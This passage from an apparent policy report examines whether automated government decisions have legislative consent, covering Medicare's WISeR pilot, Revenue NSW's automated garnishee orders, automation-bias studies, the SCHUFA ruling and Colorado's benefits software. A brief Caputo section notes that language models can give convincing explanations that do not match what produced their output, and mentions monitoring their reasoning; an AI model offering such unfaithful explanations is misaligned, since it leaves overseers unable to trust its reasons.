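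Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, also defends reliance on existing law, but mostly because he expects legislatures to pass few new statutes on government AI. He thinks there will be a success story for every horror story. Statutes are also hard to draft, because a narrow definition of AI misses the crude tools that have done some of the worst damage, while a broad one covers nearly everything a modern government does. He therefore expects disputes over these systems to go to court, and wants lawyers to adapt ordinary administrative law to them. He also warns that new procedures can weaken governments that are already too cautious.

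Engstrom acknowledges that existing law has little reach. When one person wins an appeal against a benefit decision, the fault in the system usually remains. American courts also deliberately avoid reviewing most decisions about whom an agency investigates, and agencies use much of their ranking software for those decisions. An agency can therefore act lawfully where there is little legal scrutiny, and its lawfulness is then poor evidence that anyone consented.

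Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the same body of law to decide when delegation is legitimate. He writes about governing AI itself, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test a model thoroughly, rather than about benefit claims. But he starts from a problem that Anna's city shares. Legislatures created expert agencies that know more than their overseers and may drift from their purpose, and administrative law developed ways to use these agencies without simply trusting them.

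He draws five lessons. First, overseers can balance capability against control, since too much interference wastes an agency's expertise and too little lets it pursue its own aims. Second, delegation should be for specific, limited purposes, and some decisions, perhaps including the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with people or under close human direction. Third, overseers who cannot judge whether an answer is right can insist on a sound procedure, with the true reasons for the decision and a complete record of the evidence. Fourth, people affected by a rule should have a say in making it. Fifth, relying on someone more competent is not always a mistake.

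These lessons apply quite well to public offices. The one difficulty is that a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match what led to its output, whereas an office can state exactly why a fixed-rule program produced its result. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of models, together with monitoring of their written reasoning, could eventually offer a better guarantee of true reasons than human agencies give. Those methods are still imperfect, so for now an office that must give true reasons has grounds to prefer a fixed-rule program.

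His lessons also depend on someone noticing the delegation when it happens. Congress passes a statute when it creates an agency, but an agency may delegate decisions to software just by signing a purchase order.

### Why silence is not consent

In the best-known defence of tacit consent, Locke argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws, even if they are only "travelling freely on the highway". By that standard, Anna's walk to the office counts as consent to the housing program.

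David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argued that the peasant no more consents by staying than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, when his only way off is to "leap into the ocean, and perish".

Hume's reply can be turned into an argument about automated decisions:

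1. Silence shows consent only if the silent party knows what the question is, has a fair chance to object, and can refuse at a bearable cost.
2. People who are subject to an automated system often do not know its operative rule, and can refuse it only by giving up something they need.
3. Legislators often do not know the operative rule either, and usually have to pass a law to stop it.
4. So the silence of the public and the legislature does not, by itself, show that either consented.

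In 1979 the philosopher A. John Simmons defended conditions much like those in the first premise. Locke's highway traveller does not meet them, so a follower of Locke could reject the premise. But Locke's broader view of consent would not help the housing office much, because his traveller agrees to obey laws made by the legislature. If the program's operative rule differs from the statute, then on Locke's view Anna consented to the statute, not the program's rule, by walking to the office.

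The second premise is true of most welfare systems but not of some other systems. For example, a driver who has read the terms and can choose between an automated parking permit and a paper one does consent by choosing the automated one.

The third premise is the most open to attack. Unlike Hume's peasant, a parliament has staff, auditors and control of the budget, and it can summon a minister. If an agency tells parliament plainly what a program will do, and parliament can easily object, its silence is fair evidence that it accepts the program.

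American law has a procedure that comes close. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must report each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, before the rule takes effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule by special procedures. Refusal is still difficult, since the president can veto the disapproval. But silence after such a report is much stronger evidence of consent than silence about Robodebt, because even the Cabinet papers on Robodebt left out the averaging.

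Under this argument, an agency can rely on a general power where software merely does the same work faster, but has reason to seek explicit permission where the software could change the result. It therefore doesn't require explicit permission for every program, which a critic might object would bring government to a halt.

### Whether a survey could replace a vote

If most people say they approve of an automated decision, a vote in parliament may seem unnecessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How Do People Feel about AI?* (2025). About nine in ten thought that facial recognition in policing was beneficial.

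But 39% of the public were also concerned about that use, rising to 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents. People can approve of a system whose mistakes they expect to fall on someone else. Parliaments also impose such risks on minorities, but their members, unlike survey respondents, have to vote in public, answer to the people affected, and keep within limits that courts enforce.

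Respondents also approve a use of AI based only on a short description. "Facial recognition in policing" could mean a search for one murder suspect or a camera on every corner, depending on settings that no short question can cover. A survey is still much better evidence of public opinion than silence, and a legislature would be wise to read one before it votes. This survey gives little support for doing without legislation, since 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

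### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Medicare programme that Schneier and Sanders criticised, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), shows how hard it can be to place a real system on the scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started it in six states on 1 January 2026. It will run until the end of 2031, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model*.

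Prior authorisation means an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional, government-run Medicare had required it for only a short list of services. WISeR adds more than a dozen procedures to that list in the six states, including steroid injections into the spine (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*).

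A doctor in Ohio who wants to give such an injection can ask a private technology company for approval first. If the doctor gives the injection without asking, the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. GAO points out that the company's review is therefore unavoidable, although CMS presents prior authorisation as optional for providers. The company may use AI for the review, but a licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse. The regional contractor that pays Medicare claims must follow the company's decision. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, and Medicare's normal appeals remain available once the contractor has denied a claim.

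CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. Hanson adds that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That should discourage careless refusals, but only where patients appeal. The arrangement also illustrates why it matters little that an algorithm has no interests of its own.

#### The power behind it

CMS relies on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress added through the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The section created an innovation centre within CMS to test new ways of paying for and delivering care that "reduce program expenditures" while preserving or improving its quality, according to the text reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*. The health secretary may waive other statutory requirements when necessary for a test. The centre receives $10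 billion for each ten-year period, and courts may not review its choice of models, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §1315a*.

CMS used the waiver power broadly. In the notice that launched the pilot, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), it waived any part of two statutory sections that might limit its ability to require prior authorisation or might "restrict what entity performs" it.

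WISeR therefore rests on a general power and a standing budget. Its defenders can reasonably argue that this is enough. Congress created the centre to try ideas that Congress had not thought of, so the absence of AI from the 2010 act proves little. Private contractors already processed Medicare claims. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, also argued that the pilot leaves Medicare's rules on eligibility, coverage and payment unchanged.

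GAO answered that a procedure can affect outcomes even if the criteria stay the same. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to companies with a new method of review and a new financial incentive, and that this could change which claims succeed. It cited a 1982 case in which a federal court held that changing who decides Medicare claims substantially affected the rights of home health agencies. GAO did not decide whether WISeR would lead to more wrongful refusals.

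#### What Congress voted on

Congress voted for the innovation centre in 2010. It did not vote on WISeR before the pilot began, and HHS never submitted the notice under the Congressional Review Act. Four senators asked GAO for a ruling in December 2025, according to a background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). HHS told GAO that the notice was exempt because it was guidance, and that the department had informally notified some members and committees. On 12 May 2026, more than four months after the pilot started, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule and that HHS should have submitted it.

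The ruling gave opponents a way to force a vote. Democrats introduced a repeal resolution on 20 May. According to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), it could escape a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill, if it came up by about 11 July. In June, the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). On 16 July, the Senate voted along party lines, 50 to 46, not to take up the Democrats' resolution (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

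That vote did not authorise the pilot, because one chamber's refusal to consider a repeal does not make law. But the senators knew about the pilot and had an unusually easy chance to move against it, so the vote is decent evidence that a majority of those voting were willing to let it run. It may be weaker evidence of what they thought of the design, because the vote split exactly along party lines and a committee led by the majority's party had just voted to cut off the pilot's funding.

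Congress also learned much of what it knows after the launch. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported in June that doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous", while officials defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for the government's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September, and described widespread delays and denials as well as reports of harm to patients. In one of the letters released in October, CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days. The letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care, as Hanson notes, but they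 do show delays that legislators could not have weighed in advance.

The House committee's bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. By the standard of *Endo*, a vote to keep the government open is very weak evidence of consent to WISeR. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents will have another chance in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. If Congress does nothing, the pilot could grow. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services, and section 1115A lets the health secretary extend a successful model nationwide without another vote.

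## How software comes to decide while an official still signs

Under WISeR, a company may use AI to review a request for treatment, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it. Public bodies that use software often give this sort of assurance about who has the legal right to decide, but that person may have little influence over the result.

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The distinction helps explain why bosses so often approve what their subordinates propose.

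In their model, a boss and a subordinate look into several possible projects, some of them disastrous. The boss has a probability E of learning enough to choose, and the subordinate has a probability e. If the boss is informed, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The share of cases in which the subordinate has real authority is therefore (1 − E) × e. If the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate effectively decides 81% of cases, although the boss gives every approval.

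The model also shows why the boss may not look harder. If B is her gain from her best project and α is the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also hers, raising E is worth B × (1 − αe) per unit. With α at 0.95 and e at 0.9, looking into the projects is worth only about 15% of what it would be without a subordinate. A boss with a reliable adviser can therefore stop checking without being lazy or dishonest. Overwork has a similar effect, because it leaves less time for each decision.

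For software, which has no preferred projects, α can stand for how often the output matches what the official would have chosen after studying the file. Suppose the housing program is right on 95 claims in 100, and the office therefore doubles each official's caseload. The officials sensibly stop opening most files. Anna's claim is one of the five in 100 that the program gets wrong, but nobody opens her file, so her back pay goes unnoticed. The law has not changed and an official still signs her refusal, but real authority has moved to whoever sets the program's rules.

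### From 6,905 bank orders to 1.6 million

Revenue NSW collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the agency's debt collection software in unusual detail, and the agency agreed that the description was accurate.

A garnishee order tells someone who owes money to a debtor, such as the debtor's bank, to pay it to the creditor instead. Historically only courts could make these orders, but the Fines Act 1996 allowed the New South Wales fines agency to make them too. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) found no mention of this power in the minister's speech introducing the bill or in the debate that followed, which concentrated on suspending driving licences and seizing property. Parliament had expressly authorised the orders, but apparently without discussing how many there might be.

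Staff originally issued the orders by hand, 6,905 of them in 2010–11. From about 2013 the agency could send them to banks electronically. In January 2016 it began using an automated system that chose the debtors and issued orders to the four largest banks without anyone approving them. In 2018–19 it issued more than 1.6 million orders. These concerned only about 237,548 people, because the system could try one bank after another until it found an account.

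The growth in garnishee orders was deliberate. Unpaid fines came to about A$400 million a year, and the agency told the Ombudsman in 2016 that it wanted to reduce debt. But software also made it worthwhile to issue orders that would probably fail. The agency recovered about A$10.1 million through garnishee orders in 2012–13 and A$11.5 million in 2019–20, when it issued over a million orders even though it suspended the system for the last three months.

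One program held the debtors' records. A second applied more than 130 rules to them every day and selected the next step, such as a text message, a bank order or a property seizure. For a bank order, a debtor had to be between 18 and 70, owe at least A$20 in overdue fines, and have been out of contact with the agency for 14 days, among other conditions. The rules favoured bank orders because they were cheap and tended to work. Every night the system sent the banks a file of names, and the banks paid over each debt, or the whole balance if the account held less than the debt.

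Debtors received no specific notice before or after an order, but Johnston explained in *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* that a person would get at least three warning notices over 90 days before the agency considered one.

The Fines Act gave the power to make these orders to the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who could delegate it to public servants. In practice, specialists in the agency drafted the rules, analysts and programmers turned them into code, and an executive director approved them, all without a formal delegation for this work. The people who maintained the rules held much of the real authority, though it formally remained with the Commissioner.

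### Three repairs

Complaints to the Ombudsman about the orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. At first, neither the Ombudsman nor the complainants knew that the agency was using automation. Most complainants had found out at a supermarket till that they couldn't pay for their groceries, or had no money for the bus home, but didn't dispute the fine itself. The agency initially offered people in hardship a refund of A$100.

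In August 2016 it began telling banks to leave at least A$447.70 in each account. It also began charging its A$65 fee only once per person, instead of for repeated orders, and dropped the fee for debts under A$400. Requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 the following year.

A protected minimum does not do enough for someone who is homeless or seriously ill. In September 2018, again after the Ombudsman and others raised concerns, the agency introduced a machine-learning model to find vulnerable people and exclude them from bank orders. Its developers trained it on the agency's records, which included about 60,000 people whom staff had already identified as vulnerable. It used features such as age, size of debt, time in prison, and whether the person had a public housing address. Anyone the model rated at least 35% likely to be vulnerable left the queue for bank orders. In November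 2018 this spared about 2,800 people, who together owed up to A$27 million.

Staff could hardly have screened that many debtors by hand, so the model probably prevented a lot of hardship, but it also left another judgement to software. The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* reports that the model's overall accuracy was 83% in April 2025, down from a reported 97% in July 2021. The agency had set no target, so it could not say whether 83% was acceptable, and its tests did not compare the model's results with staff judgement. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how many vulnerable people the model misses, because a model that classified nobody as vulnerable would have matched about 98.5% of the agency's roughly 4 million records in 2018.

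The agency made the third repair in response to a complaint about legality. In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that the agency get legal advice on whether it could automate the orders at all. The agency did not get that advice, and in March 2019 it added a human sign-off instead.

Before each file went to the banks, an official now received a summary with a row of traffic lights. The lights covered eleven conditions that everyone on the list had to meet, such as being over 18, and sixteen that nobody on it was allowed to meet, such as being dead or in custody. If every light was green, the official approved the whole file.

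But the program had already applied these conditions when it chose the names, so the lights should always have been green. A red light meant that there was a coding error or that the two sets of rules did not match. The lights were a useful test of whether the software had followed its rules, but they did not show the official whether the rules were sensible or whether a particular debtor had a good reason for not paying. The summary for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people, so spending one minute on each would have taken 123 hours.

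Complaints had already fallen to 96 by 2017–18 and to 28 in 2019–20. The protected minimum and the exclusion of vulnerable people probably contributed, since both changed who lost money and how much. The sign-off is unlikely to have made much difference to debtors. Its main purpose was to put a person with formal authority back into the process.

### Why lawyers doubted the sign-off

The Ombudsman asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, for the advice that the agency had not sought. Their opinion of October 2020 starts from the Fines Act, under which the Commissioner "may" make an order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the debtor. They concluded that someone with the power to make the order must actually be satisfied of this, and must then choose to make it.

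The first version of the system failed on both counts. Nobody had considered whether enforcement against a given debtor was authorised, and counsel could not identify any person who had decided to make the order. The protected minimum and the vulnerability model helped debtors but did not correct either failure. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) states the general rule that agencies cannot delegate statutory functions to a machine, although a machine may assist the person who holds those functions.

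The sign-off cured one defect, because a public servant with the necessary power now issued the orders. But counsel saw nothing to show that this person was satisfied of the right thing, or even that the summary gave enough information for them to be satisfied. If the official approved the file simply because the lights were green, the software's output was conclusive, even though it was split into several lights. Counsel relied partly on the *Pintarich* case, where the majority held that a decision normally involves a mental process.

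They did not insist that somebody read every file. The Act left little discretion once licence sanctions had failed, since it provided that enforcement action "is to be taken". Counsel thought an official could lawfully deal with many debtors at once if the official had first considered what kind of information was going unread and rationally concluded that it would not change the result. The official would only have to understand and endorse a policy for a group of people, which takes far less time than making 7,386 separate judgements but more thought than checking for red lights.

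The agency responded by improving the summary. In May 2021 it added five more lights and some statements about the law. In March 2022 it added an explanation of each light and a box for the official to tick to confirm that they had reached the required state of mind. In May 2023 Emmett, working with another barrister, still thought the process broke the law.

The agency then asked the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, for advice. In August 2023, he and a colleague advised that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful. They thought the Act required the official to consider very little, and that a ticked box would be evidence that the official had considered it. They acknowledged that a court might find it artificial to say that one person had engaged mentally with thousands of debtors at once.

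The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, accepted the Solicitor General's view, but noted that both sides had reasonable arguments and that only a court could settle some of the questions. In April 2024 he found that the agency's use of the system to collect fines was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. He found that its use from then until March 2022 was "wrong" because officials had lacked a clear and complete basis for their decisions, although the decisions might have been lawful. He made no adverse finding about the later version. The NSW Government announced that the agency would carry out all his recommendations.

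A court may never consider whether an order was lawful. A debtor who proved that it was unlawful would still owe the fine, as the NSW Ombudsman pointed out, so debtors have little reason to sue.

The system went from unlawful to apparently lawful without requiring anyone to spend more time on each debtor. A defender of the agency could reply that officials never had much real authority to lose, since Parliament wanted unpaid fines collected. That is a good answer to the charge that software overrode Parliament, but a weaker one on the choices the Act left open, such as whether to seize property instead or to write off the debt of someone who had not asked for this.

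Miller also objected to one of the Solicitor General's grounds for reading the official's duties narrowly, which was that the agency made so many decisions that a fuller duty would be a heavy burden. It made so many because of the software, which did not exist when Parliament passed the Act in 1996. Miller thought it circular to treat the present volume as evidence of what Parliament had meant. If courts accepted such reasoning, an agency could change what a statute required of it just by automating on a large enough scale.

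### How well people check software

Counsel wanted an official with an active mind. Whether officials can supply one is a question for experiments, and the results are mixed.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully than one should. A person might follow advice that other evidence contradicts, or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

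Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen emphasised the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it. An agency can avoid the restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Relying on discretion assumes that people know when to override software, and most studies suggest they judge this badly. Meaningful involvement usually includes helping officials understand the software, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

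In one of Green's examples, London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. In another, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode risk scores, often by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green counts both examples as failures of oversight, which is reasonable if the aim is better decisions. But the judges clearly kept their real authority, so a policy can preserve human control without producing good outcomes.

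Green's other main argument is that if a policy makes an official responsible for catching errors, managers and suppliers can blame that official when something goes wrong. The official can take the blame even after losing real authority over the decision. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man in a case that rested on a false facial recognition match. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen to use a technology with known problems on Black faces.

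The best evidence against the idea that people simply defer to algorithms comes from three experiments in the Netherlands, reported by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

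In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result and also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed a negative prediction more often when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater tendency to follow the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

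These results make it doubtful that people defer to software more than to human experts. They are less reassuring about whether officials exercise real authority, because people defer to experts quite a lot. The participants also had conflicting information and time to think about it. The official in New South Wales had a row of green lights that repeated the program's own conditions, and someone in that position is likely to approve the list with or without automation bias.

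Selective adherence is a separate reason to doubt that an override protects people. If officials question the software's mistakes about people they sympathise with but accept its mistakes about everyone else, the override helps the people who need it least.

Language models may be harder to check because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

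The trial was small. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. It is still discouraging that trained professionals, who were free to ignore the recommendations, did so much worse when some were wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI.

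This fits an exception that Green mentions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. They also had the report itself, so they knew things about the family that the score might have missed. An official who can see that Anna's March wages look odd, and has time to phone her, is in a similar position.

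An agency that wants its officials to keep real authority should give them information the software lacks and enough time to use it. It could also ask them to record a provisional view before they see the output, which Green lists among the more promising designs. Officials also need to be able to override the result. Some systems do not allow this, including an Australian tool for assessing older people's care.

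### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so agencies and companies had an obvious defence if a person made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice made that defence much weaker in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision, by refusing the loan.

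The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score that significantly affects someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her.

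In this report's terms, the court asked who had real authority. The same reasoning can apply within government. If a fraud unit's program scores Anna's claim and officials nearly always refuse claims with high scores, calculating the score may itself be the decision. The agency would then need one of Article 22's exceptions, usually the one for decisions authorised by law. An official's signature would no longer let the agency avoid the question of authorisation, which closes part of the loophole Green had criticised two years earlier.

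Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. Green notes that the service described it as only a "second opinion". Later in December 2023, the country's Supreme Administrative Court applied the *SCHUFA* reasoning to a case about the algorithm and sent it back to a lower court, because the outcome depended on how much counsellors relied on the estimate in practice.

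That can be difficult to establish. If officials agree with a program 97% of the time, they may be rubber-stamping it, or they may be checking carefully and the program may be right 97% of the time. A more informative measure is how many of the program's errors the officials catch. An agency could measure this by occasionally inserting made-up files with known errors, much as Qazi and colleagues did with their doctors. The Court of Justice did not say how strong reliance has to be, so evidence of this kind could decide future cases.

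### Chatbots that no agency approved

In all these cases an institution chose the software. An official can also bring software into a decision on their own initiative, by opening a chatbot in a browser.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report for a court deciding whether a young child should remain with the parents. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against that child. The report cited age-appropriate toys, including a doll, as evidence that the parents were supporting the child's development. According to other information in the case, the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. After an investigation, the state's Information Commissioner concluded in September 2024 that the report had understated the risk to the child, although the error did not change the outcome.

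The worker had all the formal authority the job required and signed a document that looked like any other. The department had given staff no specific guidance or training on such tools. Its records showed that nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. Many may have been there for something harmless, such as rewording an email. The Commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar services for child protection staff.

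The practice is probably common, though surveys rarely separate approved from unapproved use. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 people working in British public services such as health, education and social work. About 22% were using generative AI at work, while only 32% of all respondents thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. Many employers, including most large American agencies, have since provided approved chatbots. This removes one reason to use unapproved ones and gives employers some control over where personal data goes.

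Revenue NSW could give the Ombudsman a list of its system's rules, the dates they changed, and a sample of what the official saw. But if an official privately asks a chatbot, without approval, whether Anna's explanation sounds believable, the agency may have no record that software was involved. Anna cannot challenge advice she doesn't know about, and a court cannot ask how strongly the official relied on it. When the Victorian department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit, it had to look for signs of ChatGPT in the writing. It found them in about 100 cases, but such signs cannot prove who or what wrote a passage.

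## Rules set in software and contracts rather than in statute

An agency can approve its software, keep full records and still apply a rule that no legislature passed. A parallel algorithmic governance system is a set of rules in software, settings and contracts that applies alongside statute and can differ from it. A reviewer can test whether an agency has one by finding cases where the software's rule and the statute lead to different results, then checking which one the agency followed and how long the difference lasted.

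If software differs from the statute but staff notice within a week and apply the statute, the difference is a bug. Robodebt's income averaging differed from social security law and determined people's debts for about four years, apart from a pause, so it was clearly a rule set in software.

Even when people win appeals under the statute, the software may still determine most outcomes. Suppose a faulty rule in the program affects 1,000 people a month for 18 months, and 4% of them appeal and win. The statute then determines the outcome in 720 cases and the software in the other 17,280, but a lawyer who read only the appeal decisions would think the statute always prevailed.

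The test does not cover questions that the statute leaves open, because an agency has to answer those somehow. For these, it is more useful to ask who chose the answer and whether the legislature meant that person to choose.

### From a statute to a default setting

If the statute behind Anna's housing benefit contains one sentence about income, several people have to add to that sentence before a computer can apply it.

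| Step | Who writes it | What they write | The policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most €1,600 | Whom to help, and at what cost |
| Business rule | A lawyer in the housing office | "Monthly income" means income in the latest month on record | One month, not a yearly average |
| Specification | An analyst | If the payroll record exceeds the claimant's figure by more than a set margin, use the record | Whom to believe |
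| Code | A contractor's programmer | Read the "total paid" field in the payroll record | Back pay counts as ordinary income |
| Threshold | A fraud manager | Set the margin at €100 | How many honest people to disbelieve for each cheat caught |
| Default setting | The software's supplier | Refuse any claim over the limit unless an official steps in within five days | Who goes without money while the facts are unclear |

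Anna declared €1,200, but the record for March shows €2,100, so the program refuses her claim. A different choice at any of the last five steps would have got her the money, at least for a while. Her average over the year is €1,275. The payroll record lists back pay in a separate field, but nobody told the programmer to look there. A margin of €1,000 would have let her claim through, along with the claims of some people hiding a second job. Under a different default, she would have received the money while an official checked.

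None of these choices is obviously unreasonable. Averaging would have helped Anna, although it did great harm in Robodebt. But Parliament voted only on the first row. A court might well review the lawyer's definition of monthly income if someone challenged it. Courts, and even lawyers, are less likely to review the threshold and the default, because these look like technical settings and a manager can change them in an afternoon.

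Testing may not catch a misreading of the law, because testers usually compare the code with the specification. In a contract for Medicaid software, the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing and its supplier defined a "defect" as a fault whose result "differs from an agreed-to Specification". Under that definition, a program has no defect if it correctly follows a specification that misreads the statute.

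*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends removing the translation by writing laws that AI systems can execute directly. Its case study extends a contract into the code of a robotic guard dog called Fluffy, which then produces reasons for its actions that people can audit. If Parliament had passed Anna's income rule as code, it would have had to vote on how to define income and how to treat back pay. This approach could work well for income limits, but less well for words such as "reasonable". Members of parliament would also have to understand the code or trust someone who did.

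### Colorado's benefits system

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, is the best-known account of wrong rules in public software. It describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to determine who could receive Medicaid, food stamps and other help. Programmers had translated hundreds of rules incorrectly, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One incorrect rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

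Citron argued that programmers who change a rule while translating it into code have in effect made a new one. An agency that wants a new rule must usually publish a draft and invite comments, but agencies don't do this for code. She thought such changes could happen without bad intentions. Programmers rarely know the policy well, and a few yes-or-no questions are easier to code than a rule with many exceptions.

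By the test above, the software's rule settled the case for everyone who did not successfully challenge it. Draft rules from the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing describe the system as "the computer system that determines an Applicant's eligibility". County workers formally process the applications, but they were poorly placed to notice a wrong rule because a single moderately complex application could take them through 80 screens (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). The Center also notes that Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps. None of that money went to the families who had missed out.

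A defender of the system could say that human officials also misread the law, and that software is easier to correct. One change to the code fixes every later case, whereas an agency might have to retrain thousands of officials. This argument is good if the corrections come quickly.

Colorado later hired the consulting firm Deloitte to rewrite the old code, according to StateScoop's *Colorado’s new benefits management system has glitches*. Yet *Reform the CBMS* (2025) attributes wrongful terminations of Medicaid to the system's programming. When pandemic protections ended, many people lost coverage because the system did not recognise that they had submitted their documents. The paper also cites a 2023 audit of people who had lost out on benefits for failing to provide information, which found that more than 85% of them had never been told what information the state needed. These faults differ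 from those Citron described, so they do not show that any single wrong rule lasted for twenty years, but they suggest that a rewrite can leave a state with new differences between its software and its law. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered the technology to be replaced, partly to keep its direction under state control.

### Whether code is a kind of law

Citron applied an idea that began with the internet to government. Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, traces it to Joel Reidenberg, a law professor who argued in 1998 that a network's design imposes rules on its users much as a government does. He called these rules *lex informatica*, after the *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed independently of local rulers. Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), where he argued that law, social norms, markets and architecture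 all regulate behaviour, and that online, the architecture is code.

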